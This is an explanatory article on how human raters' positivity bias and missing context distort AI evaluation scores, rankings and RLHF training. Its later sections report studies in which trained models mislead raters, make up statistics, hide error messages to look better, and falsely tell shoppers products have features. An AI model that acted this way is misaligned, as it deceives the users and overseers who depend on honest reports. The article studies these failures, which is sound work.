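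The base-rate argument extends easily to these costs. Let p be the chance that an output is good, H the cost to the rater of wrongly marking a good output "bad", and K the cost of wrongly marking a bad output "good". Marking it "good" is the cheaper choice whenever

p × H > (1 − p) × K

If wrongly marking a response "bad" is as serious as wrongly marking it "good", a rater should choose "good" only when p, the probability that the response is good, is above 50%. But if wrongly marking it "bad" is three times as serious, the rater should choose "good" whenever p is above 25%. A rater could then believe that 70% of a chatbot's responses are bad and still give a "good" label to every response they cannot judge.

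A mistaken good rating can also be riskier for the rater than a mistaken bad one, as for a content moderator who would get into more trouble for leaving up a threat than for removing a joke. Fear of having work rejected does not always push raters towards good ratings. If the client compares workers' labels with one another, the safest label is the one other workers are likely to give, which is favourable for a system with a good reputation and unfavourable for one that everybody knows to be bad.

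There is little evidence that these incentives affect AI ratings. In the second film-chat experiment, raters had to give reasons for both high and low scores, yet hiding the user's reply still raised usefulness scores. The extra work of justifying a low score therefore does not explain the result, unless low scores are harder to justify even when every score needs a reason. A direct test would ask one group to justify only low ratings and another to justify all ratings. If effort matters, the first group should give higher ratings.

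People may also be reluctant to call a speaker a liar because it is an accusation. Street and Richardson suggest that some of their participants thought a speaker was lying but chose "unsure" to be fair. This would explain why "unsure" mostly replaced "lie" answers, even if nobody treats doubt as a sign of lying. Raters may feel less need to be fair to a chatbot than to a person on video, but they might still hesitate to fail a response without proof that it is wrong.

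### Which causes would a cannot-tell option remove?

A "cannot tell" option would not remove all of these causes, because some raters do not realize they are guessing and others are unwilling to admit it.

| Cause | Likely effect of a cannot-tell option |
|---|---|
| Guessing "good" because most outputs are good | Removes the guess, if the rater recognises it as a guess |
| Agreeing out of habit | Small, because the rater can still agree without thinking |
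| Saving effort | Uncertain, because "cannot tell" may become the new easy answer |
| Believing automatically | None, because the rater feels no doubt |
| Not noticing a gap | None, unless something alerts the rater to it |
| Avoiding the cost of a harsh label | Removes the lean only if "cannot tell" is as safe as "good" |

Payment rules could easily defeat the purpose of a "cannot tell" option. A worker who suspects that the client will treat that answer as unfinished work still has the same reason to answer "good". On Krosnick's account, people also answer "don't know" to avoid thinking, so some raters who choose "cannot tell" could have reached a verdict with a little more effort.

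The option can also raise or lower the share of favourable labels among the remaining answers. The share should fall if raters who cannot tell have been answering "good", as people apparently did after missing a label in Street and Kingstone's experiment. It will rise if they have been answering "bad", or if raters with real but tentative objections use the option to avoid a harsh verdict. Among people who judged complete statements, the share of "truth" answers rose from 54% to 61% in this way, though their number did not increase. An evaluator who dropped the "cannot tell" answers and looked only at the favourable share of the rest could think that raters had become more lenient.

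## How far can the bias shift scores and rankings?

The effect of favourable guessing on a system's score depends on how many of its outputs raters cannot judge, how often they call those outputs good, and how many of those outputs are good. The model below is a simplified illustration, not a finding from a study. In it, raters are always right about the outputs they can judge and call the rest "good" at a fixed rate, regardless of quality.

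Let k be the judgeable share, meaning the fraction of outputs that raters have enough information to judge. Let b be the default rate, the fraction of the other outputs that they call good. The true share of good outputs is q_j among those they can judge and q_u among those they cannot. Then

observed score = k·q_j + (1 − k)·b

true score = k·q_j + (1 − k)·q_u

Subtracting the second from the first gives

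error = (1 − k)(b − q_u)

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, and raters have enough information to judge only half of them. In each half, 30 of the 50 answers are good. If the raters judge the first half correctly but call 45 answers in the second half good, the chatbot scores 75% instead of 60%.

The score is too high only if b is greater than q_u. If 48 of the 50 answers that raters could not judge had been good, calling 45 of them good would have made the score three points too low. Raters can therefore strongly favour "good" and still underrate an excellent system.

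A rater who approves a bad answer after missing its error affects the score the same way as one who approves it by default. The model can therefore be applied, roughly, to the medical study by Shekar and colleagues, in which lay people accepted 95% of GPT-3's high-accuracy answers and 87% of its low-accuracy ones. If raters can correctly judge the same share k of good and bad answers and approve the rest at rate b, they accept k + (1 − k)·b of the good ones and (1 − k)·b of the bad ones. The difference is k, which is only 8% here, and b is about 95%. The physicians classed 56% of GPT-3's answers as high-accuracy. At these acceptance rates, lay people would have approved about 91% of the full set, 35 percentage points too many. The true excess is probably smaller, because the low-accuracy group included some answers that no physician had called inaccurate.

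### When the worse system wins

The table compares two chatbots, one with 80% good answers and the other with 60%. Each chatbot's share of good answers is the same whether or not raters can judge them, and the default rate is 90%.

| | Better chatbot | Worse chatbot | Lead of the better chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Score if raters can judge half of each chatbot's answers | 85% | 75% | 10 points |
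| Score if raters can judge 90% of the better chatbot's answers and 20% of the worse one's | 81% | 84% | −3 points |

When raters can judge half of each chatbot's answers, both scores rise, but the worse chatbot gains more because it has more bad answers for raters to approve. The gap shrinks in proportion to the share of answers raters can judge, so here it is half its true size. The ranking is still correct, but it takes more answers to establish. An evaluator would need about 80 answers from each chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level if raters could judge everything, and about 250 if they could judge half.

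In the study by Freitag and colleagues, the crowdworkers' scores for the German translations covered only a quarter of the professionals' range.

In the last row of the table, favourable guesses add 24 points to the worse chatbot's score and 1 point to the better one's. This 23-point difference exceeds the better chatbot's true lead of 20 points, so the ranking reverses. With these qualities and this default rate, the worse chatbot wins whenever its judgeable share is less than a third of the better chatbot's.

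The share of answers that raters can judge can differ between two chatbots even if both answer the same questions. One might give short answers that a rater can look up, while the other uses technical terms or refers to earlier messages that the rater cannot see. When raters score each chatbot separately, positivity bias then raises the second chatbot's scores more because its answers are harder to check.

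The ranking can also reverse when raters can judge the same share of each chatbot's answers, if the better chatbot leads because of the answers they cannot judge. Suppose one chatbot is very good at remembering what the user said earlier. Its answers are good 70% of the time when the visible message is enough to judge them and 90% of the time when they depend on hidden messages. For its rival, the rates are 75% and 45%. If half of the answers are of each kind, 80% of the first chatbot's answers are good, compared with 60% of its rival's. But if raters approve 90% of each chatbot's answers that depend on hidden messages, they will score the first chatbot at 80% and its rival at 82.5%.

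### More raters, same error

Suppose three raters cannot judge an answer, and each independently says "good" 75% of the time. All three say "good" 42% of the time, and exactly two do so another 42% of the time, so the majority label is "good" 84% of the time. This rises to 90% with five raters and 97% with eleven.

Majority voting exaggerates whichever way the raters lean. If 60% of the answers are really good, a single rater would rate 75% of them good, and a majority vote of three raters would rate 84% good. Averaging the ratings instead would give 75% however many raters took part, so extra raters would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 60%. Requiring all three raters to say "good" would give 42%, which is too low.

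Statistical work on evaluation often assumes that human ratings are unbiased. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, define a system's true quality as the average score it would receive from infinitely many human judgements. Any bias that raters share therefore becomes part of the true score. This makes human ratings noisy but unbiased, so an evaluator with enough of them will identify the better system. It also means that human ratings have a bias of exactly zero in their analysis of 1,324 pairs of translation systems. The definition suits their purpose of comparing automated metrics with people, but an evaluator cannot use it to find out whether the people lacked information.

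Agreement between raters may not reveal the error either. In the example of the chatbot with 60% good answers, raters can judge half of all its answers and rate 90% of the rest "good" by default. Two raters agree on every answer they can judge and, by luck, on 82% of the others, which makes 91% overall. Each rates 75% of answers "good", so chance agreement is 62.5% and kappa is 0.76. That is higher than any kappa in the film-chat experiments, although the chatbot's score is 15 points too high.

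Crowdsourcing projects often use agreement as a stand-in for quality, but *Considering assessor agreement in IR evaluation* notes that nobody had systematically checked whether higher agreement goes with higher quality. Some projects also score individual workers by how often they match the majority. *Further Insights on Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments* (Goldberg, Trotman and colleagues, 2018) cites a warning that this can create "self-fulfilling loops", in which supposedly skilled workers all give the same wrong answer. If most raters approve output they cannot judge, a rater who knows enough to object will get a low score.

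### Comparing two outputs side by side

When a rater has to pick the better of two answers but can judge neither and has no other reason to prefer one, the favourable default cancels out and the choice is random. Suppose that one chatbot deserves to win 70% of its comparisons and raters can judge half of them. It will win 70% of that half and 50% of the rest, or 60% overall, so it still wins, but by less than it should. The same effect may explain why the translators in the study by Läubli and colleagues split almost evenly on the meaning of single sentences.

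Comparison also gives raters a standard. *how pointwise evals fall apart* (2026), a practitioner's blog post about search, describes a rater who gives *Rambo III* five out of five for the query "Rambo", then sees the original film, *First Blood*, and has no higher mark left to give. According to the post, raters who know less about a subject tend to give more optimistic labels, while very knowledgeable ones can be pickier than users. The post gives no figures, but the crowdworkers in the study by Karpinska and colleagues rated GPT-2's stories as much less relevant when they saw a human story alongside.

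The rater's default assumption that an answer is good does not cancel out if the rater can judge only one of the two answers. Suppose the rater can check the 60% chatbot's answers but not the 80% chatbot's, assumes that any unchecked answer has a 90% chance of being good, and picks whichever answer seems more likely to be good. The worse chatbot then wins whenever its answer is good and loses whenever it is bad, so it wins 60% of the comparisons. Being easy to check helps a chatbot here, although it hurt in separate ratings. A preference for confident wording also does not cancel out if one chatbot sounds more confident than the other.

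A comparison also doesn't measure whether either system is good, since two terrible chatbots can split their contests evenly. Von Däniken (2023) notes in *Quis metietur ipsos metitores?* that the work of comparing systems in pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Five systems make ten pairs, and 20 make 190.

### Lenient and harsh judges of search results

In *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, Carterette and Soboroff (2010) simulated systematic errors by some of the people judging documents in a large search evaluation, the TREC Million Query track. The simulated judges included optimists, who called too many documents relevant, and pessimists, who called too few. Averages were robust, but the errors could have a large effect on the ranking of search systems. According to Goldberg and colleagues' summary of the results, the pessimists produced the best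 evaluation overall, even though systems scored lower with them than with the optimists.

Pessimists probably do well because most documents in a search evaluation are irrelevant. Suppose that 50 documents out of 1,000 are relevant. An optimist who recognises all 50 but also accepts a tenth of the others will label 145 documents relevant, about two-thirds of them wrongly. Search engines can then earn more credit for retrieving these mislabelled documents than for retrieving the relevant ones. A pessimist who accepts only 25 documents, all of them relevant, misses half of the relevant documents but gives no credit for irrelevant ones.

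Li and Smucker (2014), in *Tolerance of Effectiveness Measures to Relevance Judging Errors*, found that the best kind of judge depends on the measure. They added simulated errors to two test collections and compared the resulting scores and rankings with those from the original labels. Harsh judging best preserved the ranking on average precision and nDCG, two common measures that take account of where relevant documents appear in the results. Neutral judging best preserved the ranking on the share of relevant documents among the first ten results. On average precision and nDCG, keeping the scores themselves accurate required more lenient judging than preserving the ranking did. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that labels which give about the right score will also put the systems in the right order. In an earlier thesis, *Evaluating Information Retrieval Systems With Multiple Non-Expert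 Assessors* (2013), Li also favoured harsh judges for ranking, again based on simulations.

The preference for harsh judges may not carry over to chatbots, because most of their answers are good. If 950 out of 1,000 answers are good, systems differ mainly in their 50 failures. A harsh rater who catches all 50 but also rejects a tenth of the good answers adds 95 false alarms, which make the real failures harder to identify. A lenient rater who catches only 25 failures but never rejects a good answer could rank the systems more reliably, although the scores would be too high.

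*On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments* (Sakai, Tao and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence from real raters. The seven researchers wrote 50 search queries that reflected their own interests and judged 10,333 pairs of queries and web pages. Five students in Japan and five professional labellers in China judged the same pairs. Both groups could read a short description of what each query's author wanted, so they lacked only part of the author's knowledge.

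| Who judged | Pages marked relevant or highly relevant | Pairs of systems in the opposite order from the query authors' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Query authors | 31% | – |
| Professional labellers | 36% | 20 of 153 |
| Students | 46% | 39 of 153 |

The last column covers 18 sets of search results, ranked by nDCG on half of the queries. The students were the most lenient group overall, and their ranking was further from the authors' ranking than the professionals' was, as we would expect if leniency distorts rankings. But the students also spent about half as long on each page as the professionals (21 seconds against 41), so carelessness could explain both results. The professionals marked more pages "highly relevant" than the students did, so they were not stricter in every respect. The difference between the two groups' rankings is also uncertain because there were so few sets of search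 results.

Some of the apparent leniency was correct. Sakai and colleagues rechecked 218 pages that they had marked "not relevant" but that both outside groups had marked relevant, with at least one group choosing "highly relevant". They decided that 102 were relevant after all, and in many of their notes on the highly relevant ones they admit that they had missed them the first time. Knowing that others had approved the pages may have swayed them. Still, their admissions suggest that an evaluator who treats the informed rater's label as the truth will overestimate other raters' bias.

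Rankings were more stable in older studies by Cleverdon and by Voorhees, cited by Sakai and colleagues, in which search systems kept much the same order when different people judged the documents. Both results can hold if the errors in those older studies affected all systems about equally, since such errors shrink the gaps between systems without changing their order. Errors can still distort comparisons between systems with similar scores. In tests at the online marketplace eBay, Goldberg and colleagues found that one search engine appeared significantly better than another, but the evidence for a difference disappeared when they allowed for the judges' error rates. Imperfect labels can also hide a real difference, and McKechnie, McDonald and Macdonald (2025) consider both kinds of mistake in *Measuring Hypothesis Testing Errors in the Evaluation of Retrieval Systems*.

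### Errors that favour one system

The number of rating errors can matter less than which system they favor. *Favi-Score* (von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to measure this favoritism in automated metrics that choose between two systems' outputs. Suppose people compare systems A and B 300 times, preferring A in 100 comparisons, B in 100 and neither in 100. A metric that makes only ten errors, all turning a win for B into a win for A, will show A winning 110 to 90. A metric that makes 20 errors, ten in each direction, will correctly show a draw.

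The Favi-Score is the change in A's winning margin divided by the number of errors. It is 2, the highest possible value, for the first metric and 0 for the second. A metric with a score of 0 always has the same winner as the human ratings, however often it is wrong about individual outputs. But a metric with an error rate of 10% can put the wrong system first if the two systems are close and every error favours the worse one.

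Skewed errors can also exaggerate a correct result. In one comparison of two translation systems, people preferred the first in 24.1% of cases and the second in 18.6%, a lead of 5.5 points. COMET-22, an established automated metric, put the first system ahead by about 15 points. Von Däniken and colleagues point out that a significance test would then give far more confidence in the difference than the human ratings justify. In von Däniken's earlier thesis, the accuracy of automated metrics varied surprisingly from one system to another. If the same is true of people who lack information, an evaluator cannot measure their errors on one chatbot and assume they will be the same on the next.

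Both works treat human ratings as correct, so neither shows that human errors are skewed in this way. But von Däniken and colleagues note that two sets of human ratings could be compared in the same way, and the figures from Freitag and colleagues allow a simple version of that comparison. On a scale from 0 to 6, professionals scored the human paraphrase 0.37 points above the best machine translation. Crowdworkers rated the paraphrase 0.72 points higher than the professionals did, and the machine translation 1.16 points higher. This difference of 0.44 points put the machine translation ahead by 0.07 in the crowdworkers' ratings.

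If raters gave a fixed favourable score whenever they could not judge an output, the paraphrase should have benefited more than the machine translation, because it was harder to check. The crowdworkers' errors did not fit this simple model.

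## What happens when models are trained on such ratings?

When a developer trains a model on human ratings, a mistaken "good" changes how the model behaves, not just its score, as it would in a comparison of finished systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), this happens through the reward model, which learns to predict the raters' verdicts. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that the reward model usually learns the majority label but not how much raters disagreed about it. If raters approve nine in ten of the outputs they cannot judge, the reward model learns to predict approval for outputs of that kind.

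Whether training makes hard-to-check outputs more common depends on how much reward other outputs earn. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that light training makes a behaviour more common if outputs that show it earn a higher average reward than outputs that don't. The paper studies sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but the proof applies to any trait of an output, including being hard to check.

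Suppose a model can answer a question either plainly, so that raters can see whether the answer is right, or in technical language that they cannot follow. If raters approve 90% of the answers they cannot judge, technical answers get more approval whenever the model's plain answers are right less than 90% of the time. Plain answers therefore do better on an easy question that the model gets right 95% of the time, but on a hard one that it gets right 40% of the time, technical language raises approval from 40% to 90% without improving the answer. If raters approved only 30% of the answers they cannot judge, plain answers would do better on both questions. A high approval rate for answers that raters cannot judge thus favours technical language mainly on questions the model often gets wrong. Heavier training can change this because it gives more weight to the highest rewards, which go to answers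 that raters can see are right.

Groundless ratings do not cancel out when developers pool them. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from existing feedback data, the majority verdict about harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. A reward model trained on the full data would have learned many verdicts that depended on those raters, though inconsistent raters do not necessarily lack information.

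### More approval, but not more correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training affects raters' mistakes. They chose two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, using their own tests if they wished.

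The raters judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct verdicts. For the passage questions, the researchers trained one model with a reward model based on ratings of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed two simple tests, because raters in a pilot had relied on a few simple tests.

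| Task and reward | Change in approval | Mistaken verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' true correctness barely changed. If it did not change at all, the figures imply that wrong outputs received about 8 of the 9.4 points of extra approval with the general reward, and all 14 points for the programs. With the task-specific reward, raters approved more wrong answers and fewer right ones, and their judgments were wrong more than half the time.

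The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions do not explain the rise. Laziness does not explain it either, because raters used the full three minutes on the passage questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

### A reward model that never saw the passage

The training behind these results had a serious flaw, because the reward models for the passage questions never received the passage. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported this in a 2026 conference post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, after going through the code. The reward models were given only the question, the two answers and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

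The language model also had little information, because it received only the opening of each passage during training. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check these excerpts, and it found that 86% to 88% did not contain enough information to answer the question. In their rerun of the original set-up, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the general-reward experiment with full passages and a newer model, Llama 3.1, which could reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model but incomplete passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains most of the failure to improve, while the fall in accuracy also depended on the older model or other details of the set-up.

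Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings, and they retrained only one of the three models. They found that the problem was milder for the programs, where about a third of the task descriptions were cut short. They report that Wen's team defended the limited information as a realistic imitation of raters who cannot read everything, but the original paper does not mention this and presents the training as standard practice.

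The reward model, like a rater who lacks the context, could not see the passage. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about RLHF in general, where developers would normally supply the passage. It is better evidence about cases where the judge lacks the context and the model is unlikely to find the right answer. The model could then earn more reward only by sounding right, as in the example of plain and technical answers.

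### A favourable default or a persuasive error?

Raters accepted more wrong outputs after training, but this alone does not show that the outputs had become more persuasive. Suppose that, both before and after training, raters reject every wrong answer they can judge and approve 90% of those they cannot. If they can judge 54% of the wrong answers before training and 28% afterwards, they will accept 41% before and 65% afterwards, which matches the first row of the table. In this example, acceptance rises only because raters can judge fewer of the wrong answers.

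Other details of the passage task suggest that the model persuaded raters. Wen and colleagues let raters answer "I'm not sure", counted that as withholding approval, and had already screened out people who blindly agreed with the model. After the model's training, raters were fully confident in more of its wrong answers. One rater approved an answer because the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct", but the model had made up the statistics.

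A control experiment also counts against the idea that raters approved by default here. Wen and colleagues trained another model on true correctness alone, so its training did not reward arguing well. Its arguments were generally unconvincing and led raters to choose "unsure", so raters with little to go on tended to withhold approval, at least when they had that option.

Training made the wrong programs less readable, so raters relied on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. Raters mostly accepted these programs with 75% confidence rather than 100%. The passed tests gave them some evidence that the programs were correct, but they also approved code they could not fully follow, which is closer to approving by default.

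To tell whether raters approve by default or because they are persuaded, researchers could show them arguments from before and after training, without the passage. Raters with a fixed default would approve both sets equally often, whereas persuadable raters would approve the later set more often. The difference matters for training because a fixed default limits approval to 90% once raters can check nothing, while a model that learns to persuade can push it higher.

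### What the rater believes about the hidden part

Even a careful rater who isn't swayed by rhetoric can reward the wrong behaviour. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse a rater who sees only part of what an AI did, such as a log file, and has beliefs about the rest. For each log, the rater works out how likely each possible explanation is, then prefers the log with the higher expected value. Training on these preferences favours the behaviour that looks best to the rater on average.

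Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this can go wrong, both relative to the behaviour that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation**: the AI looks better to the rater because the rater overestimates it more.
- **Overjustification**: the AI reduces how far the rater underestimates it, but gets a worse result. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step.

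They prove that if training settles on a behaviour that looks best, while the truly best behaviour looks worse, the learned behaviour must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

In one example, an AI has installed a graphics driver and can now install CUDA, a program that needs the driver. It can install CUDA normally, install it with error messages hidden, or stop. Success earns 11 points and stopping earns 1. A visible failure loses 4 points, and a hidden one loses 5 because the user also dislikes the concealment.

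A model that stops leaves the same log as one that fails and hides it. A rater who thinks such a log has a 50% chance of concealing a failure scores it 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2. A visible failure scores −4, so the model scores higher by hiding its errors. Hiding them lowers its score only if the rater's suspicion is above five-sixths, or about 83%. At 90%, for example, the log scores −4.4.

| Chance that the installation works | Behaviour | True average value | Apparent value at 50% suspicion | Apparent value at 90% suspicion |
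|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Install, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Install, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 50% | Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Install, show errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Install, hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |
| 10% | Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |

The less suspicious rater teaches the AI to hide errors both when the installation has an even chance of working and when it will probably fail. The more suspicious rater teaches the right behaviour in the first case. In the second, the AI should stop, but stopping looks to this rater like a concealed failure, so the AI learns to try anyway and show the errors, which is called overjustification.

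Another example from the same paper is closer to positivity bias. The log shows nothing both when an optional package installs successfully and when the AI never tries to install it. In a simulation, the AI learned to skip the installation when the rater was 90% sure that no message meant success. When the rater was only 10% sure, the AI learned to produce a long log that the rater did not want.

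If developers knew what raters believed, they could account for those beliefs when using the ratings. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating feedback as a rating of what the rater thinks the AI did. Judges who approved of the simulated robot hand believed it had grasped the object, so their approval should count in favour of grasping. The method could also apply to a rater who sees a whole mathematical proof but cannot tell whether it is correct.

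This work is theoretical, and raters' beliefs are hard to obtain. In the 2024 simulations, the researchers knew the rater's beliefs exactly. Accounting for them produced the best behaviour in three of the four cases that ordinary training had got wrong. In the fourth, what the rater wanted was still ambiguous.

### Ratings given before the outcome is known

A customer who rates a shopping assistant straight after the conversation has not yet seen the product. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues trained one version of Llama-3-8B on ratings given at this point and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as finding out whether a television had the resolution the customer wanted. A larger language model played the customer and gave the training ratings. The researchers then tested both assistants on 200 people.

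| Timing of the training ratings | People's rating before the outcome (out of 5) | People's rating after the outcome | Average value of the decision (−1 to 1) | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost equally. An evaluator who collected only those ratings would have missed that one assistant helped people on average and the other left them worse off than if they had bought nothing.

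In *Machine Bullshit*, the same group (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the assistant told customers that a product had the feature they wanted, before and after the first kind of training. When the assistant had no information about the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When its information showed that the feature was missing, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Separate multiple-choice tests suggested that the model could still tell these cases apart, and that training had mainly changed what it claimed.

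The assistant's false claims were rewarded because the simulated customer believed them. A default of approving whatever is hard to judge would not explain why the assistant made them instead of admitting that it did not know. The customer's trust resembles truth bias, but the training shows only the effect of a trusting rater, not how trusting paid human raters are.

### How far the older numbers still apply

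Wen and colleagues measured acceptance rates for 2023 models with about seven billion parameters, so their figures are not estimates for current systems. Their question-answering model also could not read most of each passage. A current model can read the whole passage and usually find the answer, so it can earn approval much more easily by being right. The shopping results come from similarly small models, trained on a narrow task. Developers can also avoid using raters where software can check the output, as it can with many programs and formal proofs.

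The incentive does not depend on these models. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute it, and they say that deployed systems optimised for users' feedback have already misled people. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, learned rewards were often higher for agreeing with a user's false belief than for correcting it, and this changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried. The risk for newer models is in tasks that they still often get wrong and that raters cannot check.

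Shapira and colleagues also propose countering sycophancy by subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. Developers could in principle penalise hard-to-check outputs in the same way, but they would first need to know which outputs their raters could not judge, and a rating form that forces a choice does not record that.

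## Does giving raters the missing information, or machine help, correct the bias?

The most direct remedy for raters who cannot see the user's request is to show it to them. Siro and colleagues tried this in a second phase of their first film-chat experiment. They again hid the earlier messages in the same 40 conversations, but gave raters a short substitute. Some raters saw the user's first request, which a program found by looking for phrases such as "looking for" and "recommend me". Others saw text written by GPT-4, either a brief statement of what the user wanted or a summary less than half as long as the conversation.

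| Substitute for the earlier messages | Agreement on relevance (kappa) | Same relevance label as with full context | Agreement on usefulness (kappa) | Same usefulness label as with three earlier messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 61.0% | 0.64 | 41.7% |
| User's first request | 0.75 | 69.5% | 0.71 | 47.3% |
| GPT-4 statement of the user's need | 0.51 | 57.5% | 0.53 | 43.2% |
| GPT-4 summary | 0.60 | 61.5% | 0.63 | 53.0% |

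For relevance, only the first request brought the labels noticeably closer to those of raters who had seen everything. It worked about as well as showing three earlier messages, which had produced the same label as full context for 68.3% of responses. But the improvement was only three or four responses out of about 40, a difference that a new group of raters might have produced by chance.

Agreement on relevance rose more clearly, from 0.53 to 0.75, but this does not prove that the raters became more accurate, because raters who all read the same misleading line could make the same mistake. If a user asked for a comedy and later switched to horror, three raters who saw only the first request could all mark a good horror film "not relevant". Users in these chats rarely changed their minds, which suits the method. For usefulness, raters agreed most when they saw the first request, but their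 labels came closest to the three-message labels when they saw the summary. Siro and colleagues acknowledge that the label on which raters agreed may not always have been the most accurate.

The experiment also does not show how much the extra text reduced raters' generosity. Raters marked 60% of responses relevant when they had the summary and 52.5% when they had GPT-4's statement, but the paper gives no exact share for raters without help to compare these figures with.

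GPT-4's summaries may have helped less with relevance because they left things out. The researchers accepted a summary if it mentioned at least two-thirds of the films in the conversation, and raters complained that the summaries did not convey the user's emotions. Summaries can also include too much. The one for the *Super* conversation ends by reporting that the user was interested in the film, although the researchers had meant to hide the user's reaction from relevance raters. A rater who read this could mark *Super* relevant because the user liked it, even though it was a poor match for the request. A newer model would probably summarise more accurately, but it could still reveal the reaction unless instructed not to.

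### Why more context can make ratings worse

Raters in the first phase agreed less about usefulness when they saw seven earlier messages than when they saw three. This seems to be because a full conversation can contain conflicting evidence. The labels did not necessarily get worse, because hiding one side of the evidence makes a verdict easier to reach without making it more accurate.

Extra context can also lead raters to score something other than what they were asked to score. In the team's second experiment, raters who saw the user's reply often based their relevance scores on it, although relevance depended only on the request.

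Long conversations also take effort to read, and Siro and colleagues warn that raters who have to follow a very long dialogue may judge it less well. Suppose a user asks for a comedy in the second of 60 messages and switches to horror in the fortieth. A rater who skims and misses the change will mark down a good horror film. They may also be surer of this verdict than someone who saw only the last exchange, because they think they have read the conversation. Showing raters just the two requests would be quicker and would tell them what the user wanted, but somebody has to find those requests first, and a program that stops at the first would miss the second.

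### Searching, sources and written reasons

Showing more of the conversation does not help raters who don't know the subject. Some can look up what they need, but a search may not settle a harder question. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) hired 106 freelancers in the UK to work through 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants read GPT-4's answer, knowing it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI.

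GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so freelancers could have matched that score by accepting every answer. The half who planned their own research were right on 74%. Research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. The researchers had expected this confirmation bias, a tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The other half also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written to help people test its answer. They were right on 73%, although experts had found at least one useful point in the list for each wrong answer.

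Searching may still help with ordinary rating tasks despite these results. The researchers wrote or reworded the questions so that nobody could find the answer just by typing them into a search engine. Checking what kind of film *Super* is requires much less judgement than answering those questions.

Raters may need to search less if they can see the sources behind an answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians working in dermatology answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources, judged whether each source supported it, and decided whether to change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

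The table shows what happened when the physician and the AI system started out on different sides, with one right and the other wrong.

| Situation | Physician saw no supporting source | Physician thought a source supported the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first: switched to the AI's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| AI wrong, physician right at first: kept their own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

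Physicians were more likely to accept the AI's answer when they thought a source supported it, whether the answer was right or wrong. However, Chanda and colleagues showed sources to everyone, so the experiment did not test how physicians would have reacted to the answer alone. A physician who already found an answer convincing may also have been more likely to see support for it in the sources, in which case the sources did not cause the physician to accept it.

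The figures imply that the AI system was right in 87.5% of cases, so the physicians, like Recchia's freelancers, did no better than if they had accepted every answer. Accepting every answer would be sensible for someone who only wants the right answer most of the time. But an evaluator could not learn how often a system fails from raters who did this, because they would never mark an answer wrong.

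Asking raters for reasons has produced larger gains. In *The Many Benefits of Annotator Rationales for Relevance Judgments*, McDonnell, Kutlu and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 700 web pages for relevance to search topics. In one version of the task, workers also had to support their verdict with two or three sentences copied from the page. In another, a second worker saw the first worker's verdict and excerpt, and either confirmed or changed the verdict.

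| Task | Verdicts that matched the official relevance label |
|---|---|
| One rater, no excerpt | 65% |
| One rater, with an excerpt | 80% |
| One rater with an excerpt, plus one reviewer | 85% |
| Five raters combined, no excerpts | 86% |
| Five raters combined, with excerpts | 92% |

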